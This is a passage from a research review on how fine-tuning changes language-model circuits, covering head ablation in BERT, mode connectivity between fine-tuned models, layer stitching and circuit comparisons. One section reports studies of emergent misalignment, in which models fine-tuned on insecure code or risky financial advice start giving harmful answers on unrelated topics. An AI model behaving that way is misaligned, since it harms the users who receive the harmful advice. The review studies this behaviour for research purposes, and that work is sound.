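The choice of layers to ablate also matters in newer models. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six pretrained models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Llama-3.1-8B preferred the correct answer on only 50.5% of the negated prompts. The ablation let each token attend only to itself and the first token, so attention could not bring in information from the rest of the prompt. Ablating from a middle layer through the last layer raised Llama's accuracy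 to 67.8%, and the other five models improved by 8 to 21 points. These gains are somewhat optimistic because Zhou and colleagues report results for the best starting layer for each model.

Ablating attention a few layers at a time in Llama sharply lowered accuracy around layer 14 and raised it around layer 17. The model therefore processes negation in its middle layers, and attention in later layers overrides the result. This resembles the division among BERT's shared heads, but the experiment removed whole layers of attention, and the shortcut came from pre-training rather than fine-tuning.

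A shortcut may also depend on too many heads for a small ablation to remove it. In *Deneb-Vritra*, the shortcut is to choose an option by its name even when its description no longer matches. The model did this in 75.0% of held-out cases after the names were swapped. No single head was responsible, and ablating the ten heads with the largest effect lowered the rate only to 66.9%. Ablating twenty lowered it to 65.0%.

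### Repeated-word heads before fine-tuning

Heads 2.5 and 4.0 have the two largest effects in the QQP model and two of the three largest in the MNLI model. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these heads may already extract word overlap in BERT before fine-tuning, but did not test this. It is likely, because both models started from the same pre-trained weights, and separate fine-tuning runs would be unlikely to create the same function from scratch in the same two heads.

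Researchers have found such heads in other pretrained models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identifies "duplicate token heads" in GPT-2 small, which attend from a token to its earlier occurrence. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, were among the three heads that did this most strongly on repeated sequences of random tokens.

In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) tested three sizes of GPT-2 and the 160-million-parameter Pythia and found repeated-word heads in all four, mostly in early layers. In GPT-2 small, three heads gave the first occurrence of a repeated word 45–48% of their attention, compared with less than 1% for an earlier word that did not match. A network with random weights had no such heads, so training must produce them.

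The role of head 3.0 is disputed. Balogh found that it attends to earlier text in general, whether or not a word has appeared before. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) concludes from the head's weights and their effects that its main role is to write a "duplicate token" signal. Even the heads with a clearer role do more than detect repeats. When Balogh replaced the outputs of the four candidate heads, including 3.0, with their averages, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13.0% on sentences without one. So if accuracy drops after a repeated-word head is removed, the cause may not be the loss of repeat detection.

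The heads can also come to support new behaviour as training continues. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) follows OLMo-2 through pre-training, using prompts in which labels either recur or appear only once. The one-billion-parameter model already copied recurring labels at the first checkpoint, after 21 billion tokens, and removing sixteen duplicate-token heads stopped the copying. The model later learned to withhold a label when none recurred. In the trained model, removing the same heads raised the share of these prompts to which the model gave a label from 0.17 to 0.73, about the same as early in training.

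The core-then-extend account predicts this pattern, in which heads that supported an early behaviour become necessary for a later one. But the pattern does not hold generally, because the effect has the opposite sign in the trained seven-billion-parameter model. Each condition also had only thirty prompts.

These models all read from left to right. The closest evidence for BERT comes from versions fine-tuned to rank search results. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) found that heads in the early to middle layers match identical tokens in the query and the document, while heads in the last layers match tokens by meaning. Fine-tuning could have created these heads, so the result makes it more plausible, but does not prove, that pretrained BERT has them.

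### Needing a head and reading its output

Ablation cannot show whether later heads use the word matches from head 4.0 or contribute to the answer without using them. The core-then-extend account requires that later heads use these matches.

In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) used path patching to settle this question for a small BERT-like model that ranks documents. They compared a document such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada" with the same document plus an extra "Quebec", and passed the change in an early head's output only to chosen later heads. They found that early heads that match repeated words send information to two heads in layers 8 and 9, and to four in layer 10 that collect it for the final score.

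Later heads in GPT-2 also use a repeated-word signal. According to *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), duplicate-token heads influence where the model's induction heads attend. Induction heads continue a sequence by finding what followed the same token earlier. These examples show that the dependence Bhaskar and colleagues propose is realistic, but the team did not trace it in its own models.

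Backup heads can also hide an ablation's effect, as Eshuijs and colleagues mention. The small effects of ablating heads 2.3 and 3.11 in BERT are therefore ambiguous, and ablating more heads together might show that these two matter. Bhaskar and colleagues do not report removing all nine heads at once.

The error can go the other way if removing a head changes where later heads attend. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) controls for this by running the model twice. The first run records every attention weight. The second removes the head but reuses the recorded weights, so later heads attend to the same places and only the information they receive changes. In that study, ablation gave similar results with and without the recorded weights. In BERT, a difference between the two would help show whether later heads use word matches to decide where to attend or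 as part of the information they pass on.

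## Comparing separately fine-tuned models

The strongest evidence for distinct solutions comes from comparing separately fine-tuned models, whereas pruning and ablation examine one model at a time. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) took the 100 BERT models that McCoy, Min and Linzen had fine-tuned on MNLI, interpolated between the weights of pairs of models, and measured the loss of the resulting networks. The models fell into two groups. Loss stayed low between models in the same group but rose between models in different groups, and the two groups handled HANS differently.

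### Mixing the weights of two models

If two models have weights θ_A and θ_B, a mixed network has weights

θ(α) = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B

As α goes from 0 to 1, the weights move in a straight line from model B's to model A's. At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two models' weights. The two models are linearly connected if the loss does not rise along this line. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a set of weights at which training settles.

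A rise in loss does not by itself show that two networks behave differently. The mixed network has not been trained, so it can perform worse than both of them even when they compute the same function. For example, a network might multiply its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Its output equals its input both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1, but averaging these settings gives a = b = 0, which always outputs zero.

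Researchers expected models fine-tuned from one checkpoint to be linearly connected. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that linear connectivity is common when models share the early part of their training, or when researchers reorder one model's neurons to match the other's. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), reports that starting from a common checkpoint makes models much better connected than training them independently. But Juneja and colleagues point out that the earlier evidence came from image classification, and *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) notes that linear connectivity does not always hold elsewhere.

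To test it on text, Juneja and colleagues ranked the 100 models by their accuracy on lexical-overlap pairs where the shortcut fails, and took the five best and the five worst. They mixed the weights of each pair in steps of one tenth and measured the loss on 512 MNLI validation examples. The five best models were well connected to one another, as were the five worst. Between a top-five model and a bottom-five model, the loss rose and then fell again. This rise appears on ordinary MNLI data, where all 100 models have nearly the same accuracy.

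Differences in neuron order probably do not explain the rise. Juneja and colleagues used a method to match the neurons within each attention head across models, and the best match they found left every neuron in place. The method could have missed a better match.

### Barrier height and the convexity gap

The barrier height between two models is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds a weighted average of the losses at its ends:

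BH(A, B) = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − α L(θ_A) − (1 − α) L(θ_B)]

This measure can miss a hump if the loss first drops below its value at the ends. Juneja and colleagues therefore introduced the convexity gap, the largest barrier height between any two points P and Q on the line:

CG(A, B) = max over P and Q of BH(P, Q)

The table gives the loss at five points on three invented lines.

| Line | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Barrier height | Convexity gap |
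|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dip | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Two dips | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Ridge | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On the line with two dips, no mixed network has a higher loss than the original models, so the barrier height is zero. But the loss rises by 0.08 between the dips, so it falls from each model to a different low point.

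Any two models in a basin have a convexity gap of at most some small number ε. Juneja and colleagues' full definition also covers mixtures of three or more models, because the loss can be higher in the middle of a triangle of models than along its sides. They found such rises even among models in the same group, but these were smaller than the rises between groups.

### What the clusters predict

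Juneja and colleagues computed the convexity gap for every pair of the 100 models, then grouped models with small gaps between them using a standard clustering method. They used only in-domain loss, so HANS did not affect the grouping. This produced one cluster of 12 models and another of 88. They also fine-tuned 100 models on QQP for three epochs and again found two clusters. The table shows the mean scores. F1 combines the share of pairs a model labels as duplicates that really are duplicates with the share of real duplicates it finds.

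| Test | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS, lexical overlap where the shortcut fails | accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS-QQP | F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |

Even the best of the 12 models in the smaller MNLI cluster got only about 16% of the HANS pairs right.

Sharpness is another possible explanation. A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply, and some researchers associate sharp minima with poor generalisation. If the shortcut models sat in sharper minima, that alone might make the loss rise on the way out of them. Juneja and colleagues measured how far the loss could rise within a tiny region around each model. This measure predicted accuracy on HANS much less well than a model's position relative to the two clusters did. Cluster position also predicted scores on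 PAWS-QQP, but they report the comparison with sharpness only for HANS.

The clusters do not depend much on sample size. Using 256 examples instead of 512 weakened the correlation between cluster position and HANS accuracy to 0.65 in absolute value, but every model stayed in the same cluster. The choice of measure matters more, since clusters based on barrier height gave a correlation of only 0.49. Clusters based on the plain distance between the models' weights worked about as well as those based on the convexity gap. Distance alone probably does not determine the gap, because the two are related differently within clusters than between them.

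The QQP result is weaker evidence about the shortcut. The clusters' mean F1 scores on PAWS-QQP differ by only 0.012. If 31.3% of the test pairs are duplicates, as in the dataset as a whole, labelling every pair a duplicate would give an F1 of about 0.48, higher than either cluster's mean. The larger cluster's higher score therefore does not show that its models rely less on word overlap.

The smaller clusters may also consist of models that trained less well in general. On QQP, the clusters' means differ by 7 of the larger cluster's standard deviations in-domain, but by only 2.4 on PAWS-QQP. On MNLI, the differences are 2.5 in-domain and 1.9 on HANS. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that they measured in-domain quality on the same validation set as the convexity gap.

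Their best counterargument is that models in the smaller cluster tend to do better than the others on the constituent pairs in HANS that break the shortcut, such as those with if-clauses. This would be odd if they were simply worse models. A third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, adds a little support. Of the 48 models Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned for it, one had large convexity gaps with the rest. Its in-domain score was average, but it did better than all the others on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

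### Perhaps two shortcuts

The constituent pairs also make it harder to describe the clusters as "heuristic" and "generalising". Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while models in the larger one use syntax but tend to predict entailment whenever the hypothesis is a complete phrase of the premise. On that reading, the barrier separates two shortcuts rather than a shortcut and a robust solution.

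The description "unordered set of words" can only be approximate. Every constituent pair also has complete word overlap, so a model that relied only on overlap would get every shortcut-breaking pair of either kind wrong. The models in the smaller cluster must also use other information.

The models in the larger cluster are hardly robust either, since they fail on 70% of the lexical-overlap pairs on average. They were trained for only three epochs, whereas the late rise that Tu and colleagues observed continued until about epoch 10. The clusters therefore separate models that may not yet have made most of their improvement on HANS.

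Much of the variation in behaviour also occurs within a single basin. The standard deviation of HANS accuracy within the larger cluster is 11 percentage points, about half the difference between the two clusters. The models in that cluster closest to the boundary behave somewhat more like those in the other cluster. A model could therefore improve a good deal on HANS without changing basins.

Clusters did not appear in every setting. RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI had barriers about as high as BERT's but formed no clear groups, and they did much better on HANS. Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT in two steps, training the new classifier alone before adjusting the whole network. This greatly reduced the convexity gaps and removed the strong clustering, but the distribution of accuracies on HANS shifted only slightly. The random classifier at the start of ordinary fine-tuning may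 therefore help send runs into different basins. Models also seem able to differ on HANS without large barriers between them.

### Runs that stay and runs that drift

Juneja and colleagues compared their QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning to check whether those in the smaller cluster just needed more training. Models near the edge of the smaller cluster tended to drift towards the larger one. Models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre, so a model's position early in training can help predict its final behaviour.

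Juneja and colleagues interpret the basins as traps for training. The evidence covers only three epochs, so it does not show whether the central models would still be in the same place after ten or twenty.

Juneja and colleagues easily found bent and curved paths between the two basins along which in-domain loss, measured on MNLI, stayed almost constant, although loss on HANS rose to a peak. On straight lines between the two groups of models, MNLI loss rose without a matching rise on HANS. Training could in principle move from one group to the other with almost no increase in MNLI loss, but it would pass through networks that generalise worse.

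*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that "entropic barriers" keep training runs where they are even when low-loss paths lead elsewhere. Roughly, a path can have low loss but be so narrow that the random steps of training are unlikely to follow it. In that study, two image classifiers that shared the first part of their training ended up linearly connected if they separated late enough, and the shared part did not need to be very long. BERT models share all of pre-training and can still end up in different basins, so the choice of basin must happen during fine-tuning.

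### Image models with a planted shortcut

With HANS, researchers have to infer from a model's errors which rule it follows. Image models allow a cleaner test because an experimenter can add or remove a shortcut. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a small box to photographs of ten kinds of object, and the box's position indicated the correct label. Models trained on these images relied on the box, while models trained without it recognised the objects.

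A simple curve of low loss joined the two kinds of model, but no straight line did, even after reordering the neurons. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two trained models are not linearly connected, even after accounting for symmetries such as neuron order, they use different mechanisms. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones. The conjecture does not imply the converse, so linearly connected models can still use different mechanisms.

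Here "mechanism" means the input features that affect a model's predictions. Two models have different mechanisms if moving the box changes the accuracy of one but not the other. This definition doesn't depend on which components produce the predictions, so two models with different mechanisms could still use the same attention heads or neurons.

Lubana and colleagues also continued training the box-reliant models on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the models usually stayed linearly connected to their earlier versions and kept relying on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two versions, and the models stopped relying on the box.

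The table shows the accuracy of models trained first on images, 60% of which had a box, and then on 2,500 images without one. In the last row, the correct answer is the label the box indicates, so a model that ignores boxes should score about 10%.

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning that forces a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
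| Correct box, random object | 83.4% | 8.8% |

The ordinary models could recognise objects, but they relied on the box when it and the object indicated different classes. To remove this shortcut, Lubana and colleagues added one penalty that kept the new model from being linearly connected to the old one and another that made its internal representations similar with and without the box. Both penalties mattered, so crossing a barrier was not the only cause of the change.

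### Joining the layers of two models

Mixing weights does not show where in the network two models differ. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, used stitching, which takes the early layers of one model and the late layers of another:

output = late layers of B (early layers of A (input))

Researchers often train a small connecting layer between the two parts. Brown and colleagues used none, so B's late layers received the unmodified output of A's early layers.

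Brown and colleagues took the 10 best and 10 worst of the same 100 BERT models, ranked by accuracy on lexical overlap, and compared all 190 pairs. In 90 pairs both models came from the same group, and in the other 100 they came from different groups. Combining models from the same group barely reduced MNLI accuracy, wherever the first model's layers ended and the second's began. Combining models from different groups also barely reduced it until more than 75% of the layers came from the first model, after which it dropped considerably. The two groups therefore produced interchangeable representations for roughly the first nine of BERT's 12 layers.

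Brown and colleagues conclude that all these models build generally useful features in their early layers, and that only the final layers determine whether a model uses word overlap or syntax. The word-matching heads that Bhaskar and colleagues found in layers 2 to 4 are well inside the interchangeable layers. Heads 9.9 and 10.10, whose removal raised accuracy on if-clause pairs, are in or near the layers where the groups differ.

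However, all the models started from the same pretrained layers, and three epochs of fine-tuning may have changed the early ones very little. In that case, stitching would work even if the two groups relied on different features from those layers. Stitching the early layers of pretrained BERT to the late layers of a fine-tuned model would provide a baseline, but Brown and colleagues don't report one. They also tested the stitched models only on MNLI. Accuracy on HANS would show whether a stitched model behaves like the one that supplied its late layers.

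Brown and colleagues also compared the models' activations directly. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two layers represent a set of inputs:

CKA = ‖C_AB‖² / (‖C_AA‖ ‖C_BB‖)

Here C_AB holds the covariances between the activations of the two layers, and ‖·‖ is the overall size of a matrix. Identical representations have a CKA of 1. This measure also separated the groups only in the late layers. But Brown and colleagues describe the values as higher between the groups than within them, which would mean that models from different groups are more alike than models from the same group. That contradicts their conclusion, so the stitching result is safer to rely on.

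### Separate basins with shared early features

The two sets of findings are compatible because a basin depends on all the weights. Two models can have nearly the same early layers and still differ in their last ones. Mixing the models averages those last layers, and the average may not work, as when averaging a = b = 1 with a = b = −1 gives a = b = 0. Stitching avoids this by keeping every layer whole, so the late layers of either model can work with the features that both share.

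Two models separated by a loss barrier may still use the same components. The same heads could be active in both, with different weights in the last few layers. Neither the convexity gap nor stitching measures whether one model's components include all of the other's.

The results suggest that the models share early features and differ in how their late layers use them. This fits the ablation results in BERT, where robust answers depended on several early shared heads while some late ones worked against them. If the robust solution used the same word matches as the shortcut, the core-then-extend account would be right about the early layers, though the switching account could still be right about the late layers.

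The comparison also doesn't show what happens when one model moves from a shortcut to a robust solution. A run that ends in the larger cluster may never have been in the smaller one, and a run that improves on HANS after epoch 3 may stay in one basin throughout. The QQP models that drifted across are the closest example of such a move, but Juneja and colleagues used the loss to track their position and did not examine their components, so it is unclear whether the models added new components to the old ones or replaced them.

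Lubana and colleagues compared the same model before and after it stopped using a shortcut. But they caused the change by switching to data without the shortcut, whereas BERT's late rise happens without a change in the data.

### Narrow and general solutions in larger models

Two solutions can also fit the same fine-tuning data in larger models. A language model fine-tuned on bad examples from one field, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model that learned a narrow solution would misbehave only in the field of its training data, while one that learned a general solution would misbehave everywhere. Researchers can use this case to test whether two solutions to the same data are separate, although neither is a shortcut in the sense used for HANS.

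Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for separate minima by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice. They lowered the learning rate smoothly in some runs and raised and lowered it repeatedly in others. If ordinary training could reach a narrow solution, some runs should have fitted the training data at least as well as others while giving clearly fewer harmful answers elsewhere. They found no meaningful difference of this kind, and the largest gap between runs shrank as they added evaluation questions. This is only weak evidence against separate solutions, because the runs may all have reached one minimum, or several that all produce broad misalignment, and the experiment did not measure the barriers between them.

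A more direct test blocks the general solution during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter model not yet trained on bad examples. Nadaf gave the model the same response after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in the residual stream defined a small subspace, a set of directions related to the kind of speaker the model represents. Adding this subspace's signal to the model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, without any fine-tuning.

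Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing the subspace from its activations at every step. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. However, removing the original subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the data were meant to teach.

If the narrow and general solutions were separate, the model should still have been able to learn the narrow one when the general one was blocked. The result suggests that both depend on a structure that existed before fine-tuning, much as the shortcut and the robust solution in BERT may both depend on heads that match repeated words. The result comes from a single model, and the intervention may have made the training examples harder to learn. Many heads and MLP layers can also write to this subspace of the residual stream,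 so the experiment does not show which components the two behaviours share.

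## Comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning

If BERT already matched repeated words before fine-tuning, the core of its later solution may have come from pre-training. One way to test for such a core is to extract a model's circuit for a task before and after fine-tuning and compare the two. The studies below do this with other models and tasks. Here, S is the pretrained model's circuit and R is the fine-tuned model's.

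High containment shows that fine-tuning reuses existing parts, but because most of these tasks have no known shortcut, it doesn't show that a model with a shortcut extends that shortcut into a robust solution.

### Keeping track of seven boxes

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies how models keep track of objects. Each prompt puts seven objects in lettered boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and ends with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "Box F contains the". Guessing at random among the seven objects gives 14% accuracy.

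"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms" compared Llama-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna was fine-tuned on user conversations, and Goat and FLoat on arithmetic. Goat was trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, and FLoat was trained without it.

Path patching backwards from Llama's answer revealed a circuit of 72 heads in four groups, counting a head twice if it works at two token positions. Five "structure readers" collect information at the first mention of the box's letter. Twenty "position detectors" pick up this information where the question repeats the letter, and seven "position transmitters" carry it to the last token. Forty "value fetchers" then use it to attend to the right object and copy that object into the answer. Patching showed that the detectors and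 transmitters mainly carry the object's position in the list, but the exact role of the structure readers remained unclear.

Prakash and colleagues ran these 72 heads alone in all four models, replacing every other head's output with its average. They later did the same with a circuit of 175 heads from Goat.

| Model | Full model | Llama's 72 heads | Goat's 175 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66% | 66% | 77% |
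| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 76% |
| Goat | 82% | 73% | 81% |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 79% |

Llama's circuit keeps 88–97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while random circuits of the same size scored 2% at most, so the fine-tuned models still use much of Llama's circuit. The same heads also work better in Goat than in Llama, but this accounts for only 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained.

Prakash and colleagues describe Goat's circuit as approximately a superset of Llama's. By their counts, 54 of the 72 heads in Llama's circuit (75%) are in the same group in Goat's. The figure is the same for FLoat, and about four heads would match by chance. Most of the heads that don't match are value fetchers, of which only 27 of 40 stay in the same group. Of the other 13, five are among Goat's position transmitters and eight are not in its circuit.

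The growth from 72 heads to 175 is hard to interpret. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't set a cut-off, and Prakash and colleagues started with 90 heads in Llama and 200 in Goat before pruning both lists. Starting with more heads made Goat's final circuit likely to be larger.

Many of the heads that Goat's circuit adds to the shared core also seem to have been useful before fine-tuning. Goat's 175-head circuit scores 77% in Llama, 11 points more than the full Llama model. Prakash and colleagues suspect that it scores higher because it leaves out heads that make Llama less likely to choose the right object. But Llama's own circuit leaves out nearly all the same heads and scores only 66%, so some of the heads added in Goat's circuit must already have helped.

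The added heads do the same jobs as the original ones. An added value fetcher could still depend on position transmitters from the original circuit, as the core-then-extend account requires, but Prakash and colleagues did not separately test the links between original and added heads.

They also ran the same prompts through Goat and Llama and copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from Goat into Llama. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama to Goat's accuracy. This does not show where the improvement arose, because the value fetchers come last and their outputs include the effects of any earlier changes. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also raised accuracy substantially. Llama's later layers could therefore use what Goat's heads produced, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had built a separate solution.

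### Stronger heads and reversed heads

None of the three fine-tuned models had trained on the box task itself. By contrast, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small directly on the task they examined, using 6,360 examples and training for 1 to 100 epochs. The task was the name-completion task that Tigges and colleagues had used, where the right answer is the name that appears only once.

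Their score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name, and it was 3.55 before fine-tuning. To measure what the added components contribute, they ran each new circuit and the original circuit in the fine-tuned model and compared the two.

| Epochs | Full model | New circuit | Contribution of added components | Reported circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 (19%) | 1.92% |
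| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 (19%) | 1.95% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 (10%) | 1.98% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 (2%) | 2.25% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 (2%) | 2.68% |

The new circuit kept growing, but the added components came to matter less. After 100 epochs, the original circuit produced about 98% of the new circuit's score. Counting components alone would wrongly suggest that the added ones had become more important.

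Most of the improvement came from heads already in the circuit. Head 9.9, which copies the right name, attended less to the repeated name and wrote more strongly to the answer. Head 10.10, originally a backup, also began copying the right name, and its direct effect on the score rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Heads that lower the right name's logit also became stronger, even after long training. A model can therefore improve at a task without losing the heads that work against it, as with the late heads in BERT that push towards "entailment".

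Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model on wrong answers, replacing the final name with the repeated one ("Mark gave flowers to Mark"). After five epochs, the score had fallen to −11.06. The heads that had copied the right name now copied the repeated one, and those that had opposed the right name now opposed the repeated one. Retraining on correct sentences restored the model's original mechanisms.

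The model therefore switched to the opposite answer largely by changing what its existing heads do. Containment would be high even though the core's function had changed. This case fits neither account well. The switch followed a change in the training data, as in the image models with a planted box.

### Finding circuits by their connections

GPT-2 gets about 98% of such sentences right before fine-tuning, according to Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They argue that fine-tuning may work differently when a model starts out bad at a task, and chose arithmetic problems to test this.

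The study used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to find circuits. EAP-IG scores the connections between a model's components by comparing a clean prompt with a corrupted one, such as "12 + 7" and "12 − 7". Path patching could test the connection from component u to a later component v by giving v the output that u produces on the corrupted prompt and measuring the change in the loss L. But this would take a separate run for each connection, and Pythia-1.4B, the study's main model, has roughly 80,000 connections.

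Attribution patching estimates all these changes together from the gradient of the loss:

estimated change = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts. The estimate fails where the loss is flat. For example, if L is the KL divergence from the model's own clean output, L is at its minimum on the clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero and every connection scores zero.

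EAP-IG avoids this by averaging the gradient at m points between the corrupted and the clean activations:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input of v) at point k

Suppose the loss is x², with x = 0 on the clean prompt and x = 2 on the corrupted one. The true change in loss is 4. The gradient is 2x, so using the clean point alone gives an estimate of 0. Averaging the gradient over the five points 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0 gives 1.6, so the estimate is 2 × 1.6 = 3.2.

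Wang and colleagues used five points and kept the 5% of connections with the highest scores. They then tested each circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the performance F of the full model:

faithfulness = 1 − |F(model) − F(circuit)| / F(model)

### Arithmetic that the pretrained model gets wrong

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA on five arithmetic tasks and extracted a circuit at each of several checkpoints. They measured how much the circuits changed by

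change rate = average over checkpoints of (number of changes since the previous checkpoint / size of the initial circuit)

In the three tasks Wang and colleagues report in most detail, the rate was two to three times as high for connections as for components. Early layers changed little. New components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, while connections were added and removed mainly in the middle layers. The changes became smaller as training went on. Wang and colleagues contrast these results with those of Prakash and Chhabra, whose circuits they describe as only gaining some components.

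Part of this contrast comes from how change is measured. A component remains in a circuit as long as one of its connections does, so if training replaces 15 of a head's 20 connections in the circuit, the head still counts as unchanged. Each component in Pythia-1.4B has about 390 possible connections, so even a circuit made of a random 5% of connections would include about 20 per component and contain almost every component. Components should therefore change less than connections even if fine-tuning had no special tendency to rewire the model.

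The change rate also adds up changes between neighbouring checkpoints. A connection whose score falls just below the cut-off and then recovers counts as two changes, even though it is in the circuit at the start and at the end. The net change over fine-tuning could therefore be smaller than the rate indicates.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the changes matter. Wang and colleagues gave extra LoRA capacity to the five layers whose connections had changed most, and compared the results with giving the same extra capacity to five random layers. They averaged accuracy over five runs.

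| Task | Pretrained | Extra capacity in random layers | Extra capacity in most-changed layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction (up to 300) | 18.3% | 77.5% | 82.7% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Number sequences | 15.7% | 81.7% | 92.2% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| Linear functions | 32.0% | 97.7% | 99.4% |

The most-changed layers did better on every task, although the margin was small on three of them. The connection scores therefore seem to identify layers where fine-tuning is useful. They do not show whether the new connections replace the old ones or use the old ones' outputs.

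Two-step problems such as "(61 − 45) × 45" provide more direct evidence on that question. Wang and colleagues merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division, then compared the result with the circuit for two-step problems. The two shared 69 of their 100 highest-scoring connections. We would expect this overlap if the model reused the simpler skills, but many of the shared connections may be common to circuits for different tasks. The circuit for addition and subtraction shared 51 of its top 100 connections with the one for multiplication and division, and 42 with the one for number sequences.

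### Faithful to a model that fails

Before fine-tuning, Pythia answered only 16–40% of the problems correctly, but its circuits had a faithfulness of at least 77.5%. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit matches the performance of the model it comes from, so a high score doesn't show that the model can solve the problems. Effective size on HANS had the same limitation at BERT's early checkpoints.

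The pretrained circuit for addition may therefore do little addition. It may mainly detect an arithmetic prompt and produce a plausible number. Comparing it with the fine-tuned circuit would then mean comparing guessing with calculating, and many of the changed connections could belong to a skill the model did not have before.

Wang and colleagues also altered between 10% and 90% of the examples and extracted the circuits again. The pretrained model's circuits stayed much more similar to each other than those from a network with random weights. So pre-training had produced stable pathways for these prompts, but this doesn't show what the pathways compute.

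On HANS, researchers could check whether a faithful circuit from an early checkpoint gives the same answers as the shortcut. But no known shortcut explains Pythia's wrong answers, so it is unclear whether the circuit before fine-tuning contains anything a correct solution could build on.

### Does the starting skill explain the difference?

A model that already solves a task plausibly needs less rewiring than one that has to learn it. But the studies also differ in other ways. Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find heads and did not report how many connections changed. Chhabra and colleagues also used path patching for the sentences about names. Llama started at only 66% on the box task, and its fine-tuning data did not contain that task.

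Chhabra and colleagues used EAP-IG, the same method as Wang and colleagues, to study GPT-2 small. They fine-tuned the model to complete prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 17XX to the year 17" with a later year, which it could already do well, and they describe the new circuit as similar to the original. This suggests that EAP-IG does not always find extensive rewiring, and it fits the explanation based on starting skill. However, they compared the circuits' components and did not count changed connections, so the difference between the two studies' results could be smaller than it appears.

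### Models trained to reason

Similar comparisons exist for models with one to eight billion parameters, which are larger than BERT but still small by current standards. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used EAP-IG to compare three methods of post-training for mathematical reasoning. Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers, supervised fine-tuning trains it on worked solutions, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, samples several answers to a problem and favours those with higher rewards.

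After distillation, the circuit kept about two-thirds of the baseline circuit's heads and all of its MLP layers, and it gained many new heads. Park and colleagues conclude that the new heads extend the original circuit rather than replace it. The heads are a better test of this conclusion than the MLP layers, which nearly every circuit includes, and about a third of the original heads dropped out.

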